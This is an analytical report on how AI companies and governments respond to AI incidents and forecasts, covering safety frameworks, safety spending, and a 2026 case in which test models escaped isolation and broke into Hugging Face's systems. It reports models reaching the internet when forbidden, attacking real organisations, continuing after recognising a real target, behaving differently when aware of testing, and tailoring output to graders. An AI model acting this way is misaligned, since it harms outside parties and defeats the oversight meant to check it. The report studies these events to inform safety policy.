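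These conditions help explain why some industries improve and others don't. Dahlin and colleagues report that over about 25 years the risk of dying in a US car accident fell by 50% and the risk of a train accident by 70%, while the measured risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. Part of that rise comes from new definitions and better counting, but hospitals showed little or no improvement. Medical outcomes are harder to learn from because patients can die after good treatment and recover after bad treatment. NASA's flights with eroded seals, the standard example of normalization of deviance, fit what Dahlin and colleagues call a "spurious success", a good result from a faulty process.

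AI companies have many chances to learn from small failures. The nine largest US airlines each averaged about three accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996, whereas a chatbot with millions of users makes mistakes every hour. But serious AI accidents are rare and differ from one another. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next.

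A developer can give an AI model the same request a thousand times to see how often it fails, which no crash investigator can do with an aircraft. But it is much harder to find out what in the training produced the behavior. Schulze, Barlow and Angus note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for organizational learning comes from settings where causes are fairly clear and failures are few. It remains uncertain, they write, whether organizations learn when causes are ambiguous and failures common, as is often the case in work on new AI models. AI tests can also produce false successes, for example when a model behaves well only because it has recognized that it is being tested.

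AI companies have skilled researchers, so they are better able than most industries to learn from accidents, at least for dangers that somebody knows how to prevent. They have good reason to fix errors that drive away customers, but less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Competition to release the next model also leaves them little time to study the failures of the last one.

Of the conditions for learning from accidents, AI companies probably most lack shared reporting. *My Accident or Yours?*, by Dahlin and Baum, distinguishes four ways to learn from accidents. A company can analyze its own accidents, copy what other companies did after theirs, adopt an outside investigator's recommendations, or follow rules that regulators wrote after studying many accidents. The last two depend on an outside agency, and in US aviation the NTSB does much of that work. Public catalogs list thousands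 of AI incidents, but in most countries no agency has the power to examine a developer's records after a failure, establish the cause and publish it for competitors. Other developers therefore depend largely on what the company responsible chooses to disclose, as they did after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

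## How much AI safety work has been done without an incident to prompt it?

Companies and governments have adopted many AI safeguards without an incident to prompt them, but they have spent little on safety compared with what they spend on AI. Forecasts or alarming test results prompted most of the best-known safeguards adopted before July 2026. The record suggests that before harm occurs, people accept cheap safeguards and resist expensive ones.

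Other AI harms had already happened when these measures were taken, so the test is whether each measure came before any serious harm of the kind it guards against.

### Acting on forecasts

A *frontier safety framework* is a document in which a developer of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the protections it will add if a model shows them. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for such abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first framework to September of that year and counts twelve published examples. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote the first, and OpenAI followed in December. Both frameworks addressed dangers that no model was then known to have caused, such as AI help in making biological weapons. Government pressure also contributed. OpenAI's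 *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* presents the company's framework as part of keeping promises OpenAI made at international summits.

The first government institutes for testing advanced AI also followed warnings. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT's release was sudden and widely publicized, like a focusing event, but it involved no disaster. By the end of 2024 the two institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 models under an agreement with the company.

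The European Union's AI Act responds to both past and predicted harms. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, partly because of existing harms such as software that discriminated against job applicants. Negotiators added rules for the largest general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and these are based mostly on predicted harm. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations must take extra precautions, whether or not the model has hurt anyone.

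California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. No AI system had caused harm on that scale by then. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the law, argued that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode.

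A year before signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the state sue them over serious harm. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. SB 53 asked much less of the companies, and the leading ones already published safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes more than California and New York require, including regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators. A company can have business reasons for supporting stricter rules, as the aviation leaders who wanted federal rules in 1926 did, because a law also binds its competitors.

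### Acting on test results

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters that block help with biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. The Claude 4 family was the first to need this level, according to Contrary Research, which studies technology companies for investors. Anthropic acted because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its biology threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so. Two months later OpenAI took a similar step for its ChatGPT agent, also without firm evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

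Work to prevent hacking is a less clear example of safety work done without an incident to prompt it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos model before any general release. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* describes a partnership with leading cybersecurity companies to fix thousands of previously unknown software flaws that the model had found. But Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, so it knew that hackers would misuse its models. OpenAI's limits on its Astra model are even weaker evidence because they followed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

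The most recent case is in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that no one yet relied on. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI then separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and they moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems, which had been several years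 away, to the first half of 2027.

Nobody had reported misuse of these weaknesses. But the two companies had been through the events of July and consulted the government closely on what to disclose, so it is hard to say what either would have done alone a year earlier. They also defended continuing the research, arguing that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

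| Safeguard | Date | Main prompt | Similar harm beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposed 2021 | Forecasts and existing harms | Yes for discrimination, no for catastrophes |
| Frontier safety frameworks | From 2023 | Forecasts, then government pressure | No |
| Government testing institutes | 2023 | Expert warnings after ChatGPT | No |
| Anthropic's stricter biology protections | May 2025 | Test results | None known |
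| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Expert forecasts | None of the size the law describes |
| Limited access to Claude Mythos | April 2026 | Test results | Yes, on a smaller scale |
| Limits on cryptographic findings | December 2026 | Test results | None known |

Like a list of famous reforms that followed disasters, this list is selective. It leaves out the forecasts that nobody acted on, so it can show that some people act early but not how often.

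### How much money is involved

The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI systems doing research took about 12%. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it publishes such figures because computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify.

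Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research and development took between half and three-quarters of that, and safety's 6% share of that work's computing in July held all quarter, safety work used about $300 million to $450 million of computing power. At that rate, it would use $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

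Anthropic spent $433 million on all its computing in 2023, and it may now spend about that much on safety computing in one quarter. Safety spending can grow very fast while remaining a small share of the total.

The 6% also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish their use of computing power every two weeks, and that any work with a meaningful benefit for capabilities count as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This definition would probably produce a lower safety share than counting all work that improves safety. In their invented example, safety research with no meaningful capabilities benefit takes 4% of computing power, filters against misuse take another 4%, and capabilities research takes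 64%.

OpenAI introduced its new safety monitoring after the July incident. The monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure is for compute added on top of other work, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%.

Money from outside the companies is much smaller:

- Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute £100 million in 2023, and the US institute received about $10 million in 2024.
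- Leading AI companies and charities set up a $10 million AI Safety Fund for outside researchers.
- Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest charitable funder, gave roughly $50 million in 2023.

Some of these budgets have probably grown since. But Anthropic spent an average of about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so Britain's £100 million would have covered a little over one day of its spending.

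The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over those years, but the rest of the field also grew quickly.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI warned that such systems might try to kill or enslave people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". No incident had prompted the pledge, which is one of the largest any company has made on a forecast alone.

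The team never got close to the promised 20%. About six people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that leaders repeatedly rejected its requests for more chips. One said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the rest at the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

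In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

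Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Without Sutskever, nobody on the team had the standing to win arguments over computing power. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. In either case, the pledge, like Canada's mask stockpile, depended on someone continuing to defend it, because the company reassessed its computing budget every quarter.

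Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised computing power would have become a smaller share of the company's total each year, because it was set at 20% of the 2023 amount rather than 20% of each year's total. OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year, according to one estimate (You). If its computing power grew at that rate, the promised amount would have been 20% of the total in the first year, 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth.

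### Is this too little?

Several researchers have proposed benchmarks for safety spending, all far above current levels. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, more than five times Anthropic's share. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports the economist Charles Jones's 2025 estimate that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI would be worthwhile. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year, roughly 200 times the estimate above for Anthropic's safety computing.

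These figures are high because the possible loss is large. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. If AI had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, removing that risk entirely would be worth about $10,000 per person per year. One percent of US GDP is about $900 per person, so under the expected-loss rule, spending that much each year is justified if it removes at least 9% of the risk.

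The weak point of these arguments is whether the money could remove that much risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", because even at the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year. But the paper compares a risky future with one in which the spending makes safety certain, so its estimate shows what a guaranteed solution would be worth and gives little indication of what the next billion dollars of research would achieve.

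Gan models a developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces every later danger. In the model, if customers gave up about two months' worth of normal service so that the developer could do extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it started lower. Gan presents these numbers as consequences of assumed risks, and they depend largely on the assumption that more computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge.

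People who think current spending is adequate have several arguments. LeCun and others consider the danger too remote to justify these sums. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* criticizes earlier estimates for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering its incentives. It also notes research suggesting that faster technological progress can bring safety sooner, in which case slowing down to be careful could delay it.

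A different reply is that a dedicated safety team's share of resources understates a company's safety work, because testing of current models is spread across the company. Responding to Leike in 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasized rigorous testing of the models the company was building over theoretical work on future ones. Tsoy's model also implies that competition can push firms to spend heavily on preventing errors that annoy their customers.

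That last argument doesn't extend to harms that fall on outsiders. The case that companies underinvest in preventing those harms is strong, though nobody can say by how much. Anthropic's own statements also suggest underinvestment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* predicts that its figures would shift if companies agreed to slow down together, so fear of falling behind may be part of what keeps the safety share at 6%. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, commits the company to balancing shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

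### Can an alarming test replace an accident?

In principle, a test should be better than an accident because it gives a warning without the damage. Hertwig's students were also more cautious when they were told the odds than when they learned them from experience, and a test result resembles being told the odds. But near misses that do no damage often make people less careful, and nearly every alarming AI test does no damage.

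Frontier safety frameworks partly address this by setting the response before anyone sees the result, which NASA had not done for the shuttle's eroded seals. Under OpenAI's first framework, the company could release a model only if its risk rating was "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and could keep developing it only if the rating was "high" or below.

But the company that would pay for the response also writes the rule and runs the test. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework lets it relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that it would release the model anyway, with limits. The release may be consistent with both versions of the framework, since the 2023 version rated models after safeguards. Still, a reader of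 that version could reasonably have expected a "critical" rating to stop a release.

Tests seem to substitute best for incidents when their results are hard to dispute. Other cryptographers can check whether an attack on an encryption method works, which helps explain why HAWK's designers gave up in a day. Biology tests are harder to interpret because they measure how much a model helps people with parts of a task that nobody will let them finish, and Anthropic could conclude only that it was unable to rule out the danger. Tests of whether a model would deceive its developers are harder still to interpret, because the model may recognize that it is being tested.

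Test results also persuade fewer people than accidents do. They first reach the researchers who ran the tests, who were probably worried already. Voters and most legislators see at most a technical report, with no television footage. Test results may be enough to get a company to adopt a safeguard it can switch on by itself, such as a filter, but they have not yet persuaded any leading company to give safety a third of its research budget.

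## What did AI companies change after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, and began monitoring tests it had not been watching. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests, searched its old records, and found that its own models had also broken into real companies. This is the closest test so far of whether a visible incident raises AI safety investment. The companies' responses suggest that it does, at least for safeguards against a repeat of the same accident. But most of the paused work had resumed by early September. OpenAI had a second reason to act, because its tests in August suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

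### The sequence of events

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI system it cannot identify |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 28 | Employees of several AI companies publish a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
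| July 30 | Anthropic reports three incidents of its own |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that Astra may have reached its "critical" level for hacking ability |
| August 18 | OpenAI describes its pauses and new safeguards |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its investigation |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |

Hugging Face, which suffered the damage and could make the repairs itself, moved fastest. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), by July 16 it had closed the flaws the intruder used, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. The intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend.

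OpenAI connected its tests to the intrusion only on July 20. In its statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) promised strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". It also withdrew from research use the unreleased model that had done most of the damage, and brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to help investigate.

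### What OpenAI's response cost

The fullest account of the response is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of publication.

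*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety. Other research and work on customer products continued, so much of the computing power probably went to other uses. The pause therefore hurt OpenAI mainly by causing delay. The hold on the largest run lasted a little over five weeks if it began when OpenAI disclosed the incident.

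Monitoring requires ongoing computing. It adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models only, mainly in training and tests where advanced models use tools. If, for illustration, that work took a quarter of OpenAI's research computing, monitoring would add about 5% to the total, nearly as much as the 6% share Anthropic reported for all its safety work.

The investigation itself was cheap by comparison. Outside experts told Fortune that its computing power probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is only about three hours of Anthropic's average spending on computing in the third quarter. The estimate excludes the time of staff OpenAI moved to security and safety work, which may have cost more.

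Under one of its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity when monitoring software raises an alert of the most serious kind, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is valuable mostly because it establishes in advance that the people who want to continue have the burden of proof. Before the Challenger launch, NASA had put that burden on those who wanted to delay.

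### Did the incident cause these changes?

OpenAI has explained the safeguards in several ways. On August 18 it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* similarly reports that the company called them part of a broader tightening as models improve. But in its own August 18 post, OpenAI named both the incident and Astra as reasons. Two weeks later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems.

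Astra's cyber capabilities are a serious rival explanation for OpenAI's decision to slow the model's development. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest risk level in its safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So OpenAI would probably have delayed Astra even without the incident.

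The dates and scope of the measures help to separate the effect of the incident from that of Astra's rating. The first controls came in July, before the Astra result. The new monitoring rule for training and tests applies to every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the incident and had not been rated critical by OpenAI. Astra's rating can't explain why OpenAI applied the rule to models less capable than Astra. On August 7 OpenAI added a further requirement, for Astra alone, to monitor the model whenever it used tools.

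| Measure | Likely cause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on models that run code in research | Incident | Work resumed case by case |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Both | Over by August 18 |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest run | Both | Ended August 28 |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's training and tests with tools | Mostly the incident | Extended in a similar form to Astra's customers |
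| Slower development and release of Astra | Test results | OpenAI judged it safe to release on September 1 |
| Anthropic's pause in hacking tests | Incidents | Tests running again by August 31 |

The two causes may also have interacted. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra within days of the test results and less than three weeks after admitting its part in the incident. Executives who had just dealt with the incident may have been more willing to assume the worst. However, both OpenAI and Anthropic had acted on similarly uncertain results about biological weapons in 2025, without having experienced such an incident.

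OpenAI also had reason to play down the incident's influence. Calling the changes a reaction would imply that its earlier safeguards had been inadequate, which would be awkward while it faced questions from state attorneys general. Most likely, the incident caused the early controls and the wider monitoring, while the Astra result delayed that model and probably lengthened the other holds.

### The signs that OpenAI missed

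OpenAI had several chances to act before its models reached Hugging Face. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent (a model working through a task by itself) exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a later security problem did not know how significant the team's finding was.

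The next warning came on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the same unauthorized message board. The staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

On July 5, OpenAI opened a formal security incident after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team blocked the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had found another way onto the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11, two weeks after the alert that staff had decided not to act on.

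The June 27 decision is more like NASA's treatment of its damaged seals than the May episode is, because staff looked into the warning and carried on. The July 5 response is closer to structural secrecy, because the leaders in charge had not heard what the internal team saw in May.

Security teams receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless, so judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had correctly dismissed. Still, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have triggered a quicker response.

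OpenAI also had a suitable safeguard before the incident. It used software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and ran it on much of its advanced training but not on these tests. When the company later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The harm persuaded OpenAI to pay for wider coverage. This is about the easiest case for learning from an accident, because the company already knew how to build the protection.

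Willison (2026) describes a September report that OpenAI's agents had already attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. If that is right, entering an outside company's systems was not enough to prompt the August measures. The difference in July was that the victim had published an account of the attack before OpenAI knew its models were behind it.

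### What other companies found

Other companies learned of OpenAI's accident secondhand, and Anthropic acted on the news within two days. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff began searching past hacking tests on July 23. Among 141,006 test runs, they found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations. The earliest dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the access.

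Those six runs are about one in 23,500, which explains why nobody had noticed them. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6) of including at least one of the six, and a random 10% sample about a 47% chance. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, so it could easily have gone on believing it had never had such an incident.

Anthropic's tests were meant to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran them, had left a connection open. Anthropic's models had not forced their way out of a sealed environment, as OpenAI's had, and they had been told that everything around them was a simulation. For these reasons, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It did not excuse the models entirely, because one continued after recognizing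 that its target was real.

The search was a response to another company's accident, but most of what followed was a response to Anthropic's own. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, after finding the first suspicious records. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers working with reduced safeguards now have to check that the environment is sealed before each test and monitor it during the test.

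Before any of this came to light, Anthropic had also made changes that took substantial time and resources. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after signs that the model was learning to tailor its output to its grader. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. This may have taken more staff time than its response to the incidents.

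The April work shows that a forecast can lead a company to spend heavily. Anthropic acted because it expected stronger models to attract more capable attackers. But the work largely missed tests run by outside contractors, where the incidents occurred. Accidents are better than forecasts at revealing precautions that nobody thought of.

Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's wider pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on August 14 Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, criticized Anthropic for not responding to OpenAI's pause after warning so often about the pace of development. Anthropic argues that it had already put safety ahead of speed in the spring, and that slowing the whole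 field requires an agreement every company can verify.

Meta's case also involved Irregular. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident after The Information wrote about it, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error. In a separate statement on outside testing, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website because Irregular's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular paused those tests and added safeguards. Because the incidents at three companies came partly from one contractor's tests, they are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than three unrelated failures would be. Sharing a contractor also means that one repair can protect several developers at once.

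Google, by contrast, knew in July that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during testing, but disclosed this only in September, when The Wall Street Journal asked. It interpreted the near miss as reassuring, explaining that the model had caused no harm and had stopped as soon as it recognized a real company. Google may be right that its model behaved better than its competitors' models, but because it kept quiet, other developers could not learn from the cases for two months.

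On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported an incident in its own testing, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, with its usual protections against hacking switched off. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol did similar things in UK tests, and that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had used an accidental connection to look up test answers.

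The institute examined its case further in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and reported no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI's admission. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. By the end of the first day, a copy of the signature list had 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

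It is difficult to say how much the incident contributed to the letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, connects the letter to the alarm over Hugging Face, but its main subject was AI systems that help design their own successors, which Anthropic had warned about in June. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that many signers probably felt a general unease with several causes. Employees of rival companies may also have needed more than a week to agree on a text, though the incident could still have persuaded more people to sign.

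The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option to pause later rather than an immediate pause. Signing required little of employees, so the letter is better evidence of what they believed than of protective action.

The text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* explains that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. OpenAI's pause a few weeks later is a partial counterexample, because no competitor had agreed to match it. But the pause lasted only two weeks and did not affect the company's product work, so it does not show that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its place in the market.

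### Outside investigators and the October dismissals

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident, which few companies have done for a failure inside their own research systems. Jackson and Ford credit it for this but object to the conditions. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days to study more than a thousand long records. The researchers could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although the activity had started weeks earlier, and they had no access to the unreleased model behind most of it. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to help read it.

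Six days may have been all that was practical if OpenAI wanted to publish quickly, and a longer study could follow. Even so, OpenAI chose who investigated it and decided what they saw. US airlines don't have that control over the federal investigators who examine their crashes.

Outside investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

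The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect some information, particularly about unreleased models and security flaws, and employees can break a reasonable rule for a good purpose. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Whichever side is right, the dismissals may make colleagues more careful about what they tell outside testers, which could undo some of what OpenAI gained by opening its records in August.

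### Have the changes lasted?

The companies meant the pauses to be short. By August 31 Anthropic had resumed its hacking tests and most of the training it had stopped. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and on September 1 was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Both companies resumed work under the new isolation and monitoring rules.

OpenAI also applied some of the lessons to its next product, Astra. It built a test from the incident's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual protections, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's behavior to several long-running lines of research, so the incident led to the test but probably not to most of the improvement.

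Four and a half months is too short to tell whether the safeguards will last. After a fatal accident, American coal mines stayed much safer for about two years before their safety record began to worsen. Safeguards built into the research systems, such as stronger isolation between a test and the internet, are the most likely to survive because removing them would take work. Monitoring is more likely to be cut because every day it uses computing power that researchers would like for something else.

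OpenAI hopes its future models will behave well enough never to trigger the monitoring. If they never do, it will seem unnecessary and be easy to cut, which is an example of the preparedness paradox.

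## How have governments responded to AI incidents?

Governments have responded to AI incidents within weeks when an agency already had the power to act, but much more slowly when they needed a new law. California suspended one company's driverless cars three weeks after a crash, but took 20 months to pass a law on companion chatbots after a teenager's death. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but Congress had passed no law in response by early December. Public support for AI safety rules was high long before July, so a lack of demand doesn't explain the delay.

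### Agencies that could already act

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Twenty-two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were.

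On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo, Google's sister company, from the state's freeways after a less serious failure. Several of the company's driverless cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that, according to the company, there were no collisions or injuries. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

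California legislators acted on a forecast when they gave the state power over driverless cars, before any accident had prompted them to. A 2012 law told the DMV to write rules for the cars, six years before a self-driving test car in Arizona became the first to kill a pedestrian. Accidents after the law passed gave California reasons to use that power.

A quick response can still be a poor one. By Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that holds on freeways, the ban put some passengers into more dangerous cars. But a low average crash rate is weak evidence of how a car will behave around a police roadblock, and the ban did not affect Waymo's service on city streets.

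The US government also used one of its existing powers against AI models a month before the Hugging Face incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

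Officials acted on a research finding without waiting for an attack. But export law was a clumsy tool because it shut out ordinary American users the government had not meant to restrict.

### The EU's ban on "nudification" apps

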